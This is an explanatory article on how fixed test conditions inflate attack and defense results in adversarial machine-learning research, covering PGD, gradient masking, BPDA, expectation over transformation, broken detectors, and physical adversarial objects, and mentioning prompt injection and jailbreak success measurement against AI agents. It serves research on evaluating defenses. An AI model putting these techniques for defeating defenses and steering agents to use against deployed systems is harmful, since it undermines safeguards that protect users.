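# How fixed test conditions inflate attack and defense results in AI security research

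## What a security test holds fixed and how that inflates results

Security testing of machine-learning systems means attacking a model, or a product built on one, under controlled conditions and recording how often the attack works. The practice developed around image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "turtle" or "taxi" to a picture. In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier choose the wrong label, and the altered pictures became known as adversarial examples. Researchers now also test chatbots, which people try to talk out of their safety rules (jailbreaking), and AI agents, which read web pages, emails and files and then act on a user's behalf. An agent may read text that an attacker planted in a page and follow it as though the user had written it, which is called indirect prompt injection.

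Every security test holds some conditions constant so that others can repeat it. This can inflate the results when an attacker or normal real-world variation would change those conditions. An attack fitted to one camera position may fail when the camera moves two steps to the left, in which case its published success rate is too high. Similarly, published results for a defense tested only against old attacks overstate its safety if a new attack can defeat it.

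### Terms

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defense, because without one a claim of safety is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could refute the claim by rewriting the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker who knows everything about the system and may shift each pixel by at most 0.031, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

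White-box attackers can read the model's parameters and its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each part of the input changes). Black-box attackers see only outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attackers who see the model's scores for every possible answer from those who see only the final text. Security engineers conventionally assume that all these attackers know how the defense works, a principle they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The defender may keep a small, replaceable secret, such as a key or a random number chosen fresh each time. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defense is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day, because it has only increased the computation an attack needs.

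A perturbation is a change to an input, usually bounded in size, that an attacker computes to make the model err. The standard way to compute one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the center of both attack and defense. The attacker works with the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Each round takes a small step of size α in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the picture back inside the size limit:

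xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t rounds, y is its correct label, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and Π is the pull-back. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran between 100 and 10,000 rounds, as many as the attack needed to settle. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD in training, to approximate the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on each input. They looked for parameters that minimize the average of that worst loss over all inputs.

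Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Nobody can compute that exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs the model still gets right. This gives an upper bound, because the attack may miss perturbations that would cause an error. A badly chosen step size or too few rounds will raise the figure without making the model safer.

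Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its stated goal. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, jailbreaking studies count goals met, such as harmful requests answered, rather than individual attempts that worked. The measured ASR also depends on who or what judges the answers. In an example the paper constructs, two systems each have a true ASR of 50%, and an automatic judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their measured ASRs average 60% and 46%. Tests of agents should also report clean utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when no attack is present, because an agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless.

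### A fixed environment

The environment is whatever surrounds the attack: the layout of a page, the position of an object, the viewpoint, the neighboring content. Write S(a, e) for the probability that attack a succeeds in environment e. A researcher who tunes an attack in one environment, e₀, and scores it in the same one reports S(a, e₀). What the attack is worth to someone who cannot control the environment is an average, in which each environment counts according to its probability p(e):

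delivered success = Σ p(e) · S(a, e), summed over all environments e

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) applied random rotations, shifts and lighting changes to adversarial images and recorded how often the classifier still chose the attacker's label. Earlier studies had found that adversarial examples made in the standard way often stopped working after minor changes of this kind.

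An invented example shows how much the difference can matter. A web page has five image slots, and the site places each image in one of them at random, with equal probability. An attacker wants an image patch that steers any agent reading the page. Patch A always succeeds in slot 1 and never in the others, while patch B succeeds 60% of the time in every slot.

| | Score in slot 1 only | Average over five slots |
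|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 100% | 20% |
| Patch B | 60% | 60% |

A test that always uses slot 1 overstates patch A's effectiveness fivefold and ranks the two patches in the wrong order. A research team relying on that test would choose the wrong patch to publish or to defend against first. The same problem arises in practice with agents that operate a computer from screenshots, because a patch tuned to one layout may appear in a different position on the next.

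The 20% also depends on the slots being equally likely. If the site sells slot 1 to anyone who pays, an attacker with a little money gets the 100% that the fixed test reported. So the choice of p(e) should be part of the threat model, and a tester who varies the environment still has to argue that the variation resembles what an attacker would face.

Nor does varying the environment settle how vulnerable the system is. Suppose a tester knows only patch A, tries it in all five slots, and gets 20%. That is a correct statement about patch A. As a statement about the agent it is far too comfortable, because patch B exists and succeeds three times as often. For the system, the relevant figure is the best average that any allowed attack can reach:

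max over a of Σ p(e) · S(a, e)

If the attacker can see which slot the site has drawn and can make a patch like A for each slot, success goes back up to 100%. So while testing a tuned attack in a fixed environment can overstate the danger, varying the environment can understate it if the attack is weak. For example, standard attacks had failed when the viewpoint changed, which seemed to indicate that real-world systems might not be at risk. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues rebuilt the attack so that each step sampled random views and improved the average result over them, a method they named expectation over transformation. The new examples kept working as the view changed.

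### A fixed attacker

A fixed, or static, attack is one the tester chose before seeing the defense and does not change in response to it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define the opposite, an adaptive attack, as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", where the adversary exploits knowledge of the defense and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then modify their system, the attacker has to start again from the modified version. An adaptive evaluation can still be weak, because the definition covers what the attacker knows and when the attack is built, but not the attacker's skill.

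Security tests of language models still usually rely on fixed attacks. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated prompt-injection testing, finds that researchers measure most reported attack success rates with a fixed set of attacks, and *AutoDojo* (2026) makes the same observation about benchmarks for agents. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), such benchmarks show whether a defense recognizes known injections, but not whether it still works once the attacker rewords them.

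Write A₀ for the stored list of attacks and A for everything the threat model allows. With the environment settled, S(a) is the success rate of attack a. Then:

reported success = average of S(a) over the list A₀

success that security depends on = max of S(a) over the whole set A

Risk measured with a fixed set of attacks is at most equal to the risk from the strongest possible attack, and in practice usually lower, because neither the average nor the maximum of a set can exceed the maximum of a larger set that contains it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary machine-learning tests, where error on a random test set may be a little high or low but is an unbiased estimate of error in general. Risk measured with one chosen attacker is biased downward from the true risk. They call the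 gap "obscurity", and a defense can widen it simply by making bad inputs harder to find, for instance through gradient masking, which leaves gradient-based attacks without useful gradients.

A second invented example concerns repetition. A filter stops 99 of 100 stored malicious prompts, so its developers report an ASR of 1%. An attacker writes new prompts, each with a 5% chance of getting through, and has 25 independent tries. The chance of at least one success in K tries at probability p is

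1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

which here is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. It takes both the repetition and the new prompts to get that far. At the filter's own 1% per try, 25 independent tries would succeed 22% of the time, and a single try with a new prompt succeeds only 5% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method's score was based on the most harmful of 392 responses to each request, while the second method had only one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

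Real attempts are often not independent, though, because they fail for the same reason. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used planted text to give an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had carried an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have raised the average to almost 100%. Some tasks must therefore have resisted almost every attempt, which fits the wide differences between tasks that CAISI found. In the same work, attacks written for that particular model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

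The third invented example combines two attacks on an image classifier. Each breaks 40 of 100 pictures, with 10 pictures broken by both. A report that counted only the best single attack would put robust accuracy at 60%. But an attacker can try both attacks on every picture, and together they break 40 + 40 − 10 = 70, so robust accuracy is 30%.

For this reason Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and again Carlini and colleagues a year later, ask evaluators to take the worst result for each input first and only then average over inputs. In symbols, with f equal to 1 when the model classifies the attacked input correctly and 0 when it does not:

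mean over inputs x of ( min over attacks a of f(a(x)) )

Averaging over the attacks is worse than quoting the best one. If the tester adds a third attack that never succeeds, the average success in the example drops from 40% to 27%, while the per-picture figure stays at 70%. DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defenses, scored defenses by such averages, even across different threat models. Carlini (2019) pointed out in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that a robustness of 60% would then describe an adversary who picks a threat model at random, picks a random attack from those studied under it, and fails 60% of the time, and that "no attacker would follow this protocol."

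### A fixed task

Tests of agents can also hold fixed the task the user assigns. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that most tasks in the widely used agent security benchmarks take one to three steps and involve one or two applications. According to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's actions in these tasks typically depend only on the user's first message, not on anything it finds along the way. An attacker can then succeed with a template written in advance. In a longer task, where each step depends on the last file opened, the same template might make no sense by the time the agent reads it, so simple tasks can inflate the attack's measured success rate.

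Fixed tasks can also make a defense look better than it is. A filter that deletes every instruction from every document the agent opens can keep clean utility high if no task in the benchmark needs those instructions. Real users do ask agents to follow the installation steps in a file or the directions in an email, and when *AgentDyn* included helpful instructions of this kind, some filters reduced utility to nearly zero.

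A stored list of attacks can only understate the strength of the best allowed attack, so the direction of the error is known in advance. A fixed set of tasks can misstate clean utility in either direction, because clean utility is an average over the jobs people actually bring, and the benchmark's jobs may be easier, harder, or just different.

### One success and every allowed attack

An attack paper claims that a system can be broken, and one success within the threat model proves it. A defense paper claims that a system resists every attack the threat model allows, so a single successful attack refutes the claim, while no number of failed attacks can prove it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this asymmetry for image classifiers, but it is older than machine learning and not limited to it. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argued that people can observe that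 a computer system is insecure but never that it is secure, because the failure may not have happened yet.

More random testing does not show how a system will perform against an adversary. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, so the system will almost certainly look flawless. An adversary searches for the failing input instead of sampling at random.

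Mathematical proof can partly solve this problem. Certified methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the best known attack sets an upper bound. The gap between the two can be large. Croce and colleagues note that the lower bound is often well below the true robust accuracy, and Carlini and colleagues add that a certificate generally covers only the specific inputs checked.

Attackers still have to follow the rules despite this asymmetry. If a defense is claimed to be safe against changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

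Existence claims are also narrower than they tend to look in print. Patch A's success in slot 1 proves that an image can steer the agent, but "Patch A works 100% of the time" is a claim about a rate and must be supported by the average over slots. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction. Red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults, can serve as an "existence proof" without any measurement, and their objections apply once someone turns the results into percentages and compares them. Re-testing patch A with moving slots would cut its success rate from 100% to 20%, but the vulnerability would still exist. By contrast, a re-test can refute the claim that a filter is secure by finding one new way past it.

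Even a sound existence proof shows only that something can happen, not that it will. Herley, who has spent a career studying passwords and their supposed rules, mentions using a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

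## Image-classifier defenses tested against fixed attacks, 2016–2018

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers proposed many defenses for image classifiers and reported high robustness. Other researchers broke many of these defenses within about a year, under the same threat models that the developers had chosen. Most of the experiments used three public image datasets: MNIST, with 70,000 grayscale handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, with 60,000 small color images in ten classes such as airplane and truck; and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

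### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). A classifier first computes a raw score z for each class, called a logit, and a final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature pushes the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for every training picture. For example, a badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities at the same high temperature, and runs it at temperature 1 after training. The developers expected that training on these probabilities,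 instead of on a single correct answer for each picture, would make the network less sensitive to small changes in the picture.

The developers of defensive distillation tested it with one attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to choose a few pixels and then changes them drastically. They took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, tried to make the model assign each image each of its nine wrong labels, and let the attack alter up to 112 pixel values. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. It also shrank the gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, which they took as a sign of a smoother and more robust model. They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but wrote that an attacker who knew about the defense had no clear way to adapt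 to it. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which is roughly PGD with a single step.

The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed how to adapt an attack to the defense. Training at temperature 100 divides every logit by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger. On MNIST, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature is set back to 1 after training, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided.

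As an invented example, suppose the top class leads the runner-up by 5 in an ordinary network. The softmax's slope there is about 0.007, which is large enough for an attack to use. In the distilled network, the lead is 500 and the slope is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in, even though the misclassified pictures still exist.

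Carlini and Wagner modified JSMA to divide the logits by the temperature T again before computing the gradient, and made two smaller changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, but they warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the changes to distilled networks.

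A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three stronger attacks. Each kept a different quantity small: the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean length of the change, or the largest change to any one pixel. All three succeeded on every distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they were tried on. Distillation made the attacks slightly harder, raising the average Euclidean length of the change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but from a very small base.

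The most informative experiment varied the distillation temperature. Raising it made the older attack, JSMA, fail more often but had no visible effect on how close the nearest adversarial example was. JSMA's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. With the new Euclidean attack, the correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed was −0.05. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after the correction for temperature, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

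An attacker could also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network on the target's output labels, attacked the substitute, and ran the resulting images through the target. These images fooled distilled networks at every temperature tested. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) broke distillation with an attack that needs only the model's final label. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defense's developers, acknowledged that the original method destroyed the gradients that attacks relied on instead of reducing the model's error. They proposed a revised version and attacked it from substitute models to check for the same fault, but only on MNIST.

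### Ten detectors

Because correctly classifying adversarial examples had proved difficult, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three attackers. The first did not know about the detector and ran the strong Euclidean attack from 2016. The second knew everything, including the detector's parameters. The third knew the detection method but not the parameters, and practiced on a copy trained on separate data.

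Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. None withstood the fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

For detectors that are themselves neural networks, the tailored attack treats the detector's verdict as one more class. With ten ordinary classes, classifier logits Z, and a detector score D that is positive when the detector flags a picture, the combined network G is:

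G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the ten ordinary classes

G(x)₁₁ = (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)

The eleventh score is the highest whenever the detector flags the picture, so an existing attack that makes G output "truck" both fools the classifier and evades the detector.

Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the average Euclidean length of the change the attack needed, first without the defense and then with it. The "older attacks" in the first, second, third and ninth rows are the fast gradient sign method and JSMA.

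| Detection method | Claim, or result against untailored attacks | Result of the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught nearly 100% of older attacks on MNIST | 100% attack success; 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network trained to spot adversarial images | Caught nearly 100% of older attacks on MNIST | 100% attack success; 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Caught 99% of older attacks on CIFAR-10 | Evaded; 0.169 → 0.227 |
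| Principal components (main directions of variation) of the image | Adversarial images differ in the last components | Evaded by leaving those components unchanged |
| Classifier that sees only the first principal components | Attackers should need much larger changes | Less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 80% of an older attack on ImageNet, with no false alarms | Caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false alarms, without tailoring |
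| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Adversarial sets differ from natural ones | Missed sets of 100 digits and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, without tailoring |
| Likelihood of the last hidden layer's values | Adversarial images should look unlikely | No use on CIFAR-10; on MNIST 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement when random units are switched off (dropout) | Caught 96% of older attacks on MNIST, with under 1% false alarms | 98% attack success; on MNIST 2.05 → 3.68 |
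| Blurring the image before classification | Removed the fast gradient sign attack | No larger change needed |

The detector that read inner layers shows how much results depended on the attacks first chosen for testing. It caught 99% of the older attacks. Against the 2016 attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural pictures, even though the attacker was not trying to evade detection.

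The test of the detector based on an image's principal components had held the dataset fixed as well as the attack, and the detector relied on a quirk of that dataset. The border pixels of MNIST images are almost always black, and typical attacks changed them slightly, which showed up in the last components. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images on that dataset.

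Dropout held up best of the ten defenses. The detector runs the network about 30 times with different units switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with the extra-class method, it still caught 60% of the adversarial images. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that dropout did fairly well in an adaptive evaluation. They traced the attack's failure to its objective, which gradient descent could not optimize well. They replaced it with the average loss over several copies of the network with random units switched off, and the attack's success rate rose to 98%. They still called dropout the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, because on CIFAR-10 it made the necessary change to the image about five times larger, though still too small for people to see.

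### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks* introduced the term gradient masking for what had happened with distillation. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies the term to any defense that works by making the gradient too small, too noisy, misdirected or otherwise useless to the attack. Developers can do this unintentionally. The paper found that gradient masking can also inflate CLEVER, a score meant to estimate how large a change is needed to fool a model. According to *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), an attacker can get around any such defense with examples transferred from a substitute model, as long as the defended model's underlying errors remain. Carlini and colleagues later explained that existing attacks and their default settings come from work on earlier defenses, so they may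 well do poorly against a new defense even if it is no safer.

In *Obfuscated Gradients* Athalye and colleagues studied defenses whose design necessarily masks the gradient, and they described three ways in which this happens.

Shattered gradients come from a step that has no derivative or gives a wrong one because of numerical problems. If a defense rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels, a small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero.

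Stochastic gradients arise when a defense randomizes the network or the image before classification. A gradient computed from one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws using expectation over transformation, the same method used to make adversarial images that still fool a classifier when the viewpoint changes.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient of the whole chain is a product of one factor per round. If every factor were 0.5, fifty rounds would shrink the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵, while factors above 1 would make it grow exponentially. The attacker can sometimes avoid the chain by searching only among images that the repeated process would leave unchanged.

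The paper introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to handle shattered gradients. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network, which computes the answer, and a backward pass, which works out how each input affected that answer. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that has no useful derivative with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

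The simplest case is a defense that cleans the picture with some function g before passing it to the classifier f. A cleaning step is supposed to leave the picture looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. The attacker can therefore write:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the cleaned picture g(x)

The attacker cleans the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to adjust the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more of them, but it can still find an adversarial example. Using the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes works far worse, because the attacker is then optimizing against a different model from the one the defender runs.

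The paper also lists five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps, which probably means that the longer search got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes fails on some pictures, although it could simply replace the whole picture.
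- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase the attack's success.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports an experiment that shows the second sign. The researchers trained an MNIST network on one-step adversarial examples with small changes, then attacked it with changes twice as large. Examples computed on a substitute fooled the network 39% of the time, compared with 10% for examples computed on the network itself. Athalye and colleagues caution that the five signs may not reveal every case.

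### Defenses accepted at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues then examined defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They tested all nine that were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof, and left out two with proofs and one presented as secure only against black-box attacks. The nine defenses had been evaluated better than distillation, and each paper included an argument that its defense resisted attackers who knew about it. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Under each paper's own threat model, the new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

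Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code stays the same at 0.69 and the seventh digit flips only above 0.70, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defense kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack its developers had written for this encoding, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.031. BPDA replaced each jump with a gradual ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%.

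The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack. In their own tests, a black-box attack using examples transferred from another model had cut accuracy further, to 67%, which was a warning sign. BPDA cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps close to 50% at the same perturbation size, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

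Another defense randomly resized each ImageNet picture and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its developers tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of these size and position combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged gradients over random draws reduced accuracy to 0%, even when it counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

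PixelDefend used a generative model to change each image into a more probable one before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and described an attack on the full system as impractical, partly because of vanishing gradients. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%, which the attack paper counted as completely defeating the defense.

The attacks only partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the closest one that a trained image generator can produce. The researchers could always construct adversarial digits using the generator itself, and a perfect replacement step would leave these unchanged. The real step is imperfect and alters them slightly, which makes that attack fail. BPDA succeeded on 45% of digits, leaving 55% accuracy. Some of the measured robustness therefore came from errors in the replacement step.

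Later evaluations confirmed the pattern. One was a 2020 re-test of thirteen defenses. Another, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), found that two existing tests would have exposed a new defense's masked gradients.

### Why adversarial training survived

The two ICLR defenses that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. In the re-test, the version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 0.031 per pixel. Their own strongest attack had already reduced its accuracy to 45.8%, so their original claim was not inflated.

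The method runs the attack during training. In each round, PGD alters a batch of pictures to fool the current network, and the training step then adjusts the network to classify them correctly. The attack procedure stays the same, but the pictures it produces change with every update, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing a fixed set of them.

Adversarial training works only if the attack used to generate the training examples is strong. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples with large perturbations. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces but had no robustness to PGD. Thermometer encoding had the same problem because its developers had trained against their own comparatively weak attack.

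A network could also respond to PGD by learning to mask its gradients. To check for this, the team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, and the searches ended at very similar loss values with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network able to resist PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients. The experiments support this but do not rule out rare changes to a picture that do much more damage. Longer attacks did more harm than shorter ones, and white-box attacks did more than black-box ones, so the usual signs of masking were absent. On MNIST, one PGD run of 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy, and 20 runs of 100 steps left 89.3%.

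The robustness applies to a particular kind and size of change. Mądry and colleagues trained the MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. Its robustness to other kinds of change is more disputed. Mądry and colleagues found that the network also kept good accuracy when they limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, but they again tested it with PGD. Athalye and colleagues, citing another group's attack, wrote that training only on changes with a per-pixel limit gives limited robustness under other measures. They added that the method had proved difficult to apply to ImageNet.

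Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on them, against 95.2% for the same design with normal training. Its robustness was real, but it misclassified more than half of the pictures under the strongest attack, which its developers called "still far from satisfactory."

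## Printed attacks tested from a fixed camera position, 2017–2025

The classifier attacks of 2016–2018 mostly changed the pixels of a digital file. An attacker who wants to mislead a car has to change an object in front of its camera, and does not control where the camera is. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them almost head-on with a phone, and found that many still fooled a classifier. According to Athalye and colleagues, software used printed codes around each image to warp and crop the photo back to the original image's shape, so the classifier received nearly the same picture every time.

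### Stop signs at two distances

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois attacked YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used object detector, to see what happens when the camera moves. Unlike a classifier, a detector finds each object in a scene, draws a box around it and labels the box.

The researchers photographed stop signs from a car window, cropped 100 of the photos to the sign, and altered each one with three gradient-based attacks: the fast gradient sign method, a repeated version of it, and an older search method called L-BFGS. The first two could change each color value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the usual limit in CIFAR-10 tests. The team printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters, which they considered equivalent to viewing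 a full-size sign from a few meters away. The table shows the share of photos in which YOLO found a stop sign.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated version | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The repeated version cut detection by more than half at 0.5 meters but made almost no difference at 1.5 meters. Lu and colleagues argued that because a camera has a fixed number of pixels, a fine pattern blurs away as the sign shrinks in the picture, so a perturbation works only within a narrow range of scales. More distance does not always help the defender, though. The team also computed coarser perturbations using a separate traffic-sign classifier. With the coarse fast-gradient pattern, YOLO found 47% of signs at 0.5 meters, compared with 67% of unaltered signs. At 1.5 meters it found only 7%, compared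 with 30% of unaltered signs.

For a road test, the researchers attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times with a camera on the windshield. They ran YOLO on two frames per second, and it rarely missed an altered sign. In one drive, it labeled the sign a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right. The researchers gave no detection rates for the drives, but argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would stop. They also asked whether anyone could construct a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact."

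These experiments varied the camera position, but none of the three attack methods accounted for distance or angle when computing the perturbation. The researchers conceded that their attack on the detector was also inefficient, because it pushed all of YOLO's output toward zero, including values unrelated to stop signs. At 1.5 meters, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for an attack to suppress. Like the 20% score for patch A in the web-page example, the result is correct for those perturbations but is weak evidence about the detector.

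### Optimizing over many views

An answer came the same month. Athalye and colleagues built the changing viewpoint into the attack with expectation over transformation, and by the end of October they had extended it from flat images to solid objects. Let x be the original, x′ the altered version, y* the label the attacker wants, and t a transformation drawn at random from a chosen distribution T. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximizes

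average over t of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

The first term grows with the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. The second penalizes visible differences, measured in LAB, a color space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The weight λ sets the trade-off between them. Both terms use the transformed image, which is what the classifier receives.

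Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so each round uses a sample:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations, such as rotations, shifts, rescalings and lighting changes.
2. Apply them to the current x′ and run the classifier on the results.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch average with respect to x′, working back through each transformation.
4. Take a small step in that direction and clip the colors to valid values.

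For a solid object, x is the colored texture on its surface, and t renders the object in a random pose. In a given pose, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant for the background. The rendering is therefore Mx + b, and the gradient is easy to compute through the matrix M. The program had to recompute M and b for each new pose, so to save time it used batches of 40 poses, of which at least 8 were new each round.

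On 1,000 ImageNet photos with randomly chosen targets, the classifier gave the attacker's label in an average of 96.4% of random views. On 200 simulated objects the average was 83.4%, though the rate was far lower for some objects. The team then added camera noise and printing errors to the simulated conditions and 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many sides. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photos and a turtle in 2%. It labeled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%.

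Changing the angle or the lighting does not protect a classifier from an attacker who plans for it. The evidence on distance was weaker, because the 3D optimization varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, while the Illinois group had tripled theirs. The method also gives no guarantee outside the range of views the attacker chose, and a wider range generally requires a more visible change.

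### Stickers on road signs

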